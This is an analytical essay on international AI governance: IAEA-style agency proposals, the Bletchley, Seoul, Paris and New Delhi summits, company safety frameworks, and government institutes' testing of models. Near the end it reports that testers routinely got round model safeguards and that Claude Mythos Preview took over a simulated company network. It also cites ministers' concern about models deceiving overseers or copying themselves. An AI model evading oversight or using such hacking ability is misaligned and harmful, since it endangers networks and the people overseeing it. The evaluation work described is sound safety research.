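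Goertzel and Pitt had asked how an official could write a rule about AGI. This rule did so without mentioning intelligence, by using a number that a customs officer could check. Nvidia could also read that number and design chips that fell outside the rule.

Japan and the Netherlands imposed their own controls. China responded in August 2023 by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two elements that chipmakers need. Berglas and Branwen had wanted to limit chips to slow everyone down, but the United States limited a rival's supply while expanding its own. The American approach probably made a later agreement harder, since a Chinese official asked by an international agency to count the country's AI chips would have good reason to wonder who else would see the answer. The controls are also no substitute for inspection, because a licence to buy chips doesn't show what the buyer later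 trained.

### Chesterman's agency

Governments had already tried once to create an international body. In 2018 Canada and France announced a panel on AI, modeled on the UN's climate panel, and it began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI. *Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson, 2023) gives a critical account of the partnership, where Bryson was one of the first experts. At the Trump administration's insistence, the partnership's terms of reference ruled out developing norms or policy, and for three years its steering committee took this to mean that the experts could not study AI governance at all. At the first two annual meetings, the experts sat in the audience, cut off from the governments they were supposed to advise.

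In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021), the dean of law at the National University of Singapore, proposed a body with more authority, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled openly on the IAEA. He borrowed the nuclear agency's bargain, its limited mandate and the way it is run.

The nuclear bargain gave other states help with peaceful technology in return for renouncing the bomb. It also suited the nuclear powers, who knew their monopoly could not last. Chesterman thought the leading AI states might come to see their own lead in the same way, and he noted that the UN's slogan "AI for Good" sounded like Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". But he was far from sure that the United States and China would accept limits set by any outside body.

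The mandate consisted of a few red lines. States would not develop weapons that lacked meaningful human control, or AI systems that posed a real risk of escaping control. They would not ban general AI, but would agree to the principle of human control, review progress from time to time and reconsider whether research needed limits. They would also have to prevent anyone from deploying a system that could not be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer, much as transponders identify aircraft. Chesterman thought a register of every AI system would be unworkable and suggested a digital signature in the code instead. He conceded that somebody with bad intentions would leave the signature out and might be impossible to find afterwards.

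He favored the IAEA's Board of Governors as a model for running the agency, because it meets five times a year and can provide oversight that an annual conference of all members can't. He recognized that the IAEA was small, with a budget of about $700 million and some 2,500 staff, less than a quarter of the number at Tokyo's fire department. The agency he proposed would have had power only if states lent it their authority.

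Chesterman conceded in his conclusion that the IAEA's bargain dealt with weapons that are "expensive to build and difficult to hide", and he expected AI weapons to be neither. This is McGinnis's objection, though Chesterman favoured an agency. Part of the problem is that his agency would look for a signature in the code, which identifies a system already in circulation, when control is hardest. The data centres where developers train the largest models are a much better place to start, and two years later proposals focused on them.

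### OpenAI and the secretary-general

The proposal that caught on came from a company, OpenAI. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and in April several AI experts wrote articles asking for a global body. On 22 May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that AI might exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence.

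The post proposes that an international authority oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed them. The three thought that tracking compute and energy use would make this practical. Companies could start voluntarily, individual countries could follow, and the agency would come later. The proposal covers, at least in outline, the first four of the five powers that oversight requires. It includes no penalties and gives no number for the threshold.

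OpenAI placed existing systems below the threshold. It considered their risks comparable to those of other internet technologies and wanted no licences or audits for them. The company was therefore asking for strict regulation of products it did not yet sell. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, since a rule covering every chatbot would be hopeless to enforce, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in where the threshold was set.

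The argument is also in tension with the same post's claim that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, because superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and more people are trying. If that is right, an inspectorate would face the same problem a little later. It could comfortably watch twenty large projects, but as costs fell it would have to lower its threshold and watch two hundred, then two thousand, or let dangerous projects go uninspected. Tracking compute makes an agency feasible for some years, and the post does not explain what should happen after that.

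According to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023), António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said on 12 June that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. He could appoint advisers himself, and he announced a high-level body to review how the world governs AI and make recommendations. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also supported an agency and said he wanted global AI safety regulation to be based in Britain, but neither he nor Guterres had said what the agency should be allowed to do.

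### Four kinds of institution

People who called for "an IAEA for AI" that summer often meant different things. In July, Ho and colleagues, who included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published the most useful attempt to separate these meanings. They described four possible institutions.

| Institution | Existing bodies like it | What it would do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
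| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate panel | Establish what experts agree on about risks and opportunities | Little research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | The IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Set standards, help states to apply them, perhaps check compliance | Slow standards for a fast technology; states may not join |
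| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Buy or build advanced AI and share it | Could spread dangerous capabilities; access alone may not help |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | Companies may refuse access to models; draws researchers away from them |

The panel is the easiest to set up, but it has no power over anybody. It was modeled on the climate panel, whose latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, but there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. The joint laboratory could learn a great deal about dangerous models, but only those its partners chose to hand over. The body that spreads access could help oversight mainly by making the technology available only to countries that accepted the rules, much as Eisenhower's bargain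 did.

The remaining body is the governance organisation, and Ho and colleagues treat inspection as only a possibility even there. In the mildest version, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter body would check whether each country had adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether it enforced them. The strictest would find and inspect large data centres, as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. It would be harder to get states to agree to more intrusive checks.

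Their most interesting suggestion is that states could penalize uncertified countries by refusing their AI products, just as states can close their airspace to flights from countries that lack ICAO certification. This would not require a Security Council vote, so no permanent member could veto it. The penalty would worry the United States and China much less than a small country that depends on software exports, because those two have enormous markets at home and built most of the models that an agency would want to inspect.

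### Old objections in 2023

Critics replied within weeks, and many of their arguments had already appeared in the earlier literature. The fullest example is *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023). Adam Thierer, who worked at the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, considered a global regulator unwise and unlikely to work.

He repeated the garage argument almost exactly, writing that people could do AI research at home on ordinary consumer hardware. His source dated from 2016. By 2023 the claim was still true of much research, and of running or adapting a small model, but not of training anything like GPT-4. Afina and Lewis (2023) made a similar case more carefully in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, written for Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. They argued that inspectors can trace nuclear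 materials, but that AI is essentially software. They acknowledged that training might require supercomputers but thought this mattered less than how widely people would use the results.

Thierer's argument about incentives was stronger. More than thirty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines, which are much less useful than AI. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. In the same month as the open letter asking for a pause, the British government announced £900 million for an AI research resource and a supercomputer able to run large models. Kenneth Payne, who studies military strategy, called the fear of letting a rival get ahead a "security dilemma". Nobody in 2023 had a much better answer to this problem than Shulman had given a decade earlier. Ho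 and colleagues hoped that automated monitoring could check large training runs without exposing secrets, but they admitted that negotiations over verification often fail.

Thierer also pointed out that in early 2023 the IAEA had lost track of ten drums of natural uranium in Libya, and asked how anyone could control algorithms if controlling drums was this hard. The example also supports the case for an agency, because the IAEA had counted the drums and so knew that ten were missing.

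Thierer's case against a regulator rests mostly on the danger of surveillance. He criticized a set of measures from Bostrom, the last of which would monitor people closely enough to stop a destructive act before it happened. Thierer thought this would frighten researchers away from useful work and might end in a worldwide tyranny. Sotala and Yampolskiy had worried that voters would reject such surveillance, whereas Thierer worried that it might be adopted. His objection is weak against a scheme that counts chips in a few dozen buildings, but it becomes stronger if training costs keep falling and inspectors have to cover more sites.

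CNAS's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023) called it "likely a pipe dream" to establish an international AI agency fast enough to keep up with AI. Backovsky and Bryson agreed that the world could not wait twelve years, as it had for the IAEA, but they denied that the history was discouraging. They rated the nuclear regime among the most successful cases of governing a new technology internationally, and saw nothing shameful in a system that learns from its mistakes. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, also argued that AI regulation need not take decades. Both replies show that a quick agreement is possible in principle, but they give little reason to expect one.

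Ian Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, raised a more basic problem in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). He wrote that states act together only once they agree on what the threat is, and that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis likewise saw no hard scientific evidence of existential risk, and Posner's advice to wait for more information had rested on similar doubts. By 2023, though, the heads of the leading AI companies and some of the field's most famous scientists had just publicly compared the danger to nuclear war. Stewart's point is still a good one, because governments had not agreed with them. It is also the best argument for starting with a scientific panel, whose purpose is to find out whether agreement is possible.

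### Objections that were new

A leak in 2023 prompted a new objection. That February, Meta released a model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody put it on the internet for anyone to download. Meta had trained the largest version on 2,048 A100 chips for about three weeks, which an inspector could have noticed, but the finished model was roughly 130 gigabytes and fitted on a cheap portable drive. Early writers knew that software is easy to copy, but they had concentrated on catching the people who wrote it. Payne now described a giant company getting part of the way to superintelligence and then leaking its model to others who complete the work.

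Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inspectors' accounts, but a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to reach a developer before training finished, or at least make sure that the developer guarded the finished model. OpenAI's proposal included security requirements, but these would not stop companies from publishing their models on purpose, a problem Afina and Lewis raised when they wrote that open-source AI made containment even harder.

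Private ownership of the technology was another new difficulty. In the 1940s the US government kept nuclear technology almost entirely for military use. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* lists the dominance of private companies among the reasons the nuclear model fits AI badly. An international agency deals with states, and in 2023 many states knew little about what companies on their territory were training. Each government would need domestic powers to obtain that information before it could declare much to anyone else.

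Afina and Lewis also complained that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, particularly to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. AI had been causing much less harm of this kind in 2014. An agency confined to superintelligence, as OpenAI wanted, would do nothing about those harms, but that is a reason to have other regulators as well, not to give up inspecting large training runs.

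Internationally, they preferred instead a scientific panel or an expanded role for the International Telecommunication Union, which revises its radio rules at regular conferences. For AI products, they suggested the US Food and Drug Administration as a model, with audits, risk assessments and release in stages. This is in some ways tougher than the nuclear model, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market, while the IAEA cannot close a reactor. But it works only where a government has given a regulator the power to block a release, and in the summer of 2023 neither the United States nor Britain had given anyone that power over frontier models.

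## The summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Less than six months after OpenAI asked for something like an IAEA, governments began to meet about advanced AI, though not to found an agency. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted about 150 ministers, executives and researchers at Bletchley Park. Three more summits followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None of the four produced a binding agreement, but the promises made at them differed considerably.

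### Bletchley, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and that the sources of danger included problems of control as well as deliberate misuse. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. That summer, Ian Stewart had objected that states act together only once they agree on the threat. The declaration was a sign that they might come to agree, although it is much easier to agree that a catastrophe is possible than that it is likely enough to justify giving something up.

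At Bletchley, the governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which they expected to differ from country to country. They gave up no authority and took on no obligations that other governments could hold them to.

On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing, made up of ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. China was not part of it. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the testing agreement non-binding and quoted Rishi Sunak as saying that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework".

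The British hosts' *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the result as an agreement on state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. The session's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is looser. It says that tests "should" take place before and after release, and that governments "plan", depending on their circumstances, to build the capacity to run them and to share results where they can do so safely. No company promised to hold a model back until testing was finished, or to take any particular action if the testers found a problem.

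Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's new AI safety institute the access they had agreed to (cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

Participants at Bletchley did raise stronger ideas. Several thought governments would eventually have to write companies' voluntary promises into law. Participants also suggested presuming certain models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, which would create "gates" that a model had to pass before release. A legal gate would have provided the power to stop an activity. They also discussed testing models early in training and setting a standard for how often a machine could be allowed to fail. They agreed to return to these ideas at later summits.

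### The International AI Safety Report

The longest-lasting result of the Bletchley summit was a scientific report. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, to lead a group of academics in summarising the evidence on what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are. An advisory panel from the participating countries would help them. This arrangement resembled the scientific panel that Ho and colleagues had described a few months earlier.

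An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full report came out a week before the Paris summit. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out the same month as the New Delhi summit. Bengio's group also publishes updates between editions, which is sensible because a year-old finding about AI may already be wrong.

The report helps with Stewart's problem because governments that distrust each other's experts can at least argue about the same document, but no government has to respond to it.

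### Seoul, May 2024

Ten countries and the EU, the same group that had joined the testing session at Bletchley, signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) on 21 May. In an annex, the Statement of Intent, they supported the creation of AI safety institutes and said they wanted to link them in an international network, which they launched that November. Ministers from a larger group, 27 countries and the EU, signed a separate statement the next day. China signed none of these texts.

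The ministers were more specific than the leaders had been at Bletchley. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Shared thresholds would have been AI's closest equivalent to the IAEA's threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium.

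Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a "safety framework" by the Paris summit, setting out how it would manage severe risks.

Under a framework, a company is supposed to start by setting a threshold, for example that no model should enable someone with ordinary training in biology to make a dangerous virus. Before releasing a model, it tests whether people get further with the model's help than without it. If they do, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers and better security against theft, and tests again. It may release the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"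 if they could not reduce the risk enough.

That is a strong promise, and on paper it is one of the gates discussed at Bletchley, but each company decides where to put the gate, runs the test and judges whether its model has passed. Governments contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". The commitments are voluntary, contain no penalties, and let a company change its approach if it publicly explains why. They avoided Goertzel and Pitt's problem of defining dangerous AI by letting each of the sixteen companies set its own thresholds.

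### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and shifted the focus away from safety. The main themes were innovation, culture, the environment and making AI accessible to poorer countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce more than €109 billion of investment in French AI.

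The summit's statement, in the version published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 58 countries as signatories, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories, who included China, India and France, set priorities such as narrowing digital divides, protecting jobs and making AI environmentally sustainable, and announced a platform for public-interest AI. They also discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits.

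The Paris statement has a paragraph on "Trust and Safety", in which the signatories commended the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control, or include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose before Paris. CSIS's analyst thought that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, which slightly overstates the change.

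The United States and Britain refused to sign, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text did not provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The United States gave no formal reason, but CSIS reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

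Not everyone believed the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The trade body UKAI welcomed the decision not to sign, partly because it might help British firms to keep working closely with American ones. The prime minister's office denied that Britain had followed the US.

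People who wanted stronger action were disappointed with both the countries that signed and those that refused. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, had urged countries not to sign because the statement was so vague. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Bengio had published his report a week earlier, but CSIS describes him discussing it mostly at side events, while the leaders talked about growth.

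### New Delhi, February 2026

The Indian government called the next meeting the AI Impact Summit. This time the United States and Britain signed the declaration, along with China and Russia. Over the following days, the number of countries and international organisations endorsing it grew to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) was easy to sign. The copy on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade is organised around seven "Chakras", or pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. For most of these, the governments "take note" of an existing charter, platform or set of guiding principles. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk".

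The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley. In it, the governments recognised the importance of security, voluntary, industry-led measures, and "appropriate policy frameworks". They also recognised a new "Trusted AI Commons", a collection of tools, benchmarks and advice that anyone may use. It might help developers in countries with no testing programme of their own, but its use is voluntary.

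Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, saying it was too vague about governance and national security, but a year later it signed the New Delhi text, which is vaguer. The change makes more sense if the British government did not want to sign without the Americans, although it may simply have decided that staying outside had achieved nothing.

| Summit | Who signed the governments' main text | US | UK | China | What they wrote about severe risks |
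|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm is possible |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (27 and the EU for the ministers' statement) | Yes | Yes | No | Ministers named weapons and loss of oversight, and planned common thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | Praise for the earlier summits |
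| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The future of the summits is less clear than it was at the start. At Bletchley and Seoul, the governments wrote that they looked forward to the next summit. In Paris they instead listed a summit in Kigali and several other conferences, and the New Delhi text mentions no further meeting. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end so that governments could focus on the United Nations and other existing bodies.

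### How well the companies kept their promises

The Seoul commitments were due on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. By March, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had nine more to analyse, including two from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen signatories. So ten of the sixteen had published a framework by about the deadline.

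The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen companies nine days after the deadline and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten, even though each had published a document. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus, and six companies received an F.

Most of the latecomers did not catch up. By late 2025 the number of signatories had grown to twenty, and eight had still not honoured the commitment, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that France's Mistral had not published one either. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

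The research group SaferAI produced the most thorough review of the frameworks themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

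These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because the companies never promised to meet the standards of nuclear power stations. One reviewer had also helped to write the benchmark, and a company may do more in practice than it puts in writing. Even so, a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more by adopting commitments that others had already made.

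Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. The signatories had agreed in Seoul that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it often isn't possible when thresholds are worded this way. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" at the point where the company would have to pause development, and it is unclear who would decide.

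Several companies measure their risks against what competitors are already doing. If two rivals each reserve the right to relax a safeguard when the other releases a similar model without it, one careless release is enough to lower the standard at both companies without either breaking its own rules.

Britain had co-hosted the summit where the companies made these promises, but it could not enforce them. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety information that critics expected. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament whether Google had complied, and she answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and was in discussions with the developers. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini* that 60 British lawmakers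 then signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its word. They complained that the eventual report was thin and that Google would not confirm whether the British institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

On 24 February 2026, a few days after the New Delhi summit, the Seoul promise faced a more serious test than that dispute over paperwork. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company now replaced that commitment with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to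 make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires, and said that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. But the pledge it dropped was very close to the central promise of Seoul, and reviewers had ranked Anthropic first among the companies. Despite the sixteen signatures, Anthropic had no assurance that the others would also stop. It gave this as its reason, and McGinnis and Miller had expected the same problem to defeat any agreement between countries.

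### A slow build-up or a retreat

Some observers see the summits as the start of a long process. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes Bletchley as the beginning of "an iterative process of consensus-building" and notes that China stayed out of the Seoul Declaration but came back in Paris. On this view, it is a mistake to judge the summits by their latest communiqué, because international norms often begin as vague promises and governments that have met four times will find it easier to negotiate in a crisis than those that have never met.

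The best evidence for this reading comes from outside the summits. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Participants at Bletchley had suggested giving voluntary promises legal force, and California began to do so within two years.

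The governments' texts support the other reading. Governments wrote about catastrophe in 2023 and planned common thresholds in 2024, but by 2026 they had stopped mentioning risk. The summits that asked the least of signatories attracted the most signatures. Meanwhile, the models became much more capable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes companies' voluntary commitments as the arrangement in operation for the most capable systems, and also as the weakest in design. The ratings are one person's judgement, but it would be hard to argue that the Seoul commitments are stronger than the regulators and inspectorates in the comparison.

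Governments have retreated in their diplomacy on AI safety, even as a few legislatures have passed new laws. The retreat matters for these laws because they depend heavily on frameworks that companies write and revise themselves. If a developer removes a promise from its framework, regulators can no longer hold it to that promise. Common thresholds agreed by governments would have prevented this, but nobody has taken up the plan for them since Seoul.

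## How national institutes test AI models

Several governments were hiring people to test AI models while their leaders signed summit declarations. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Within a year, seven jurisdictions had an institute or something close to one, according to Araujo, Fort and Guest in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They write that the British, American and Japanese institutes have no regulatory powers. Besides testing models, the staff help write technical standards and deal with companies and with counterpart institutes abroad.

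An institute's testers see an unreleased model because the company that made it has agreed to show it to them, whereas IAEA inspectors visit plants under agreements that bind the state.

### The British and American institutes

The British government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, without an Act of Parliament. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal right to see a model. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its testers had already been working mainly on those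 security risks.

The American institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, but the institute stayed open. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which meant that both institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names in under four months. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI's new task was to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

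The American body, CAISI, has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The center still tests the same kinds of model.

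| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Renamed | February 2025 | June 2025 and autumn 2026 |
| Part of | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About $80–90 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | About 90 or more | About 30 |
| Legal power over developers | None | None |

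The British figures in the table are rough. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year government loan to CAISI's budget and puts the British budget at almost six times that total. Both comparisons give a similar British budget. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and the British staff at three times that. Together, the two institutes employ about a twentieth as many people as the IAEA.

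CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling the role temporarily.

Other countries have built smaller or looser versions. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 under the government's science and technology council, and it has focused on evaluations and standards. Singapore gave the role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre. South Korea opened an institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics laboratory. In early 2025, France linked several existing public bodies to form INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. The EU's AI Office also evaluates models, but it is a regulator.

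### From agreement to result

Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it, starts with an agreement. CAISI made its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The original agreements gave CAISI access to the companies' major new models before and after release but did not provide for publishing the test results.

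On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought in most of the leading American developers. A few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked CAISI to delete it because it would conflict with an executive order that Trump was about to sign.

Testers usually work through a connection to the developer's computers, so the model stays with the company. Developers frequently supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If safeguards block a model's answers about nerve agents, testers learn little about what information it could provide to someone who later stole it or got past the safeguards. Testers therefore measure the model's abilities first and the strength of its safeguards separately.

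CAISI can also test in classified settings. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only a government could adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model contains classified information and might reveal it. An AI company's staff would probably be unable to check the model's answers against classified material.

The time available for testing may be short. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, asks developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A developer could therefore offer only three days. According to the Congressional Research Service, possible gaps in the scheme include reviews too short to find the risks and developers who decline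 to take part.

Early tests examined whether models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. The 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities, perhaps because they cause the most immediate alarm. They are also easier to score than biological capabilities, because testers can't let a model carry a biology experiment through to the end.

The simplest hacking test is a "capture the flag" exercise. Testers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a computer system with a deliberate weakness. The model succeeds if it returns the string, so nobody has to judge the quality of its answer. The model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers run each task several times and average the results.

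The developer learns the results and may fix the flaws before release. In the United States, officials from other agencies can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group. Its members come from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. The British institute publishes summaries of some of its tests.

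After that, the developer doesn't have to do anything. NIST says the agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", and Trump's order expressly rules out using it to create a licence or any other compulsory approval for new models. According to Transformer, nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI.

### What the published tests found

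The British and American institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, four weeks after the release of the model they tested, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The model succeeded at 36 per cent of the British institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with 29 per cent for the best of the other models tested. Both teams could routinely get round the safeguards they were given to test.

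The best-known test of 2026 was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic declined to release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The British institute had early access. It had also been running the same kinds of hacking test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with older models, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *That Mythos moment*.

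AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each of these tasks tests a particular skill, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across several machines, so the institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from looking around to full control, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

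Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A success rate of three in ten can be enough for an attacker who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 83 per cent of the time. Against a real company, the first failure might alert somebody, but the simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

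A second simulation, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Mythos failed this test in April, but it got stuck in the section with ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

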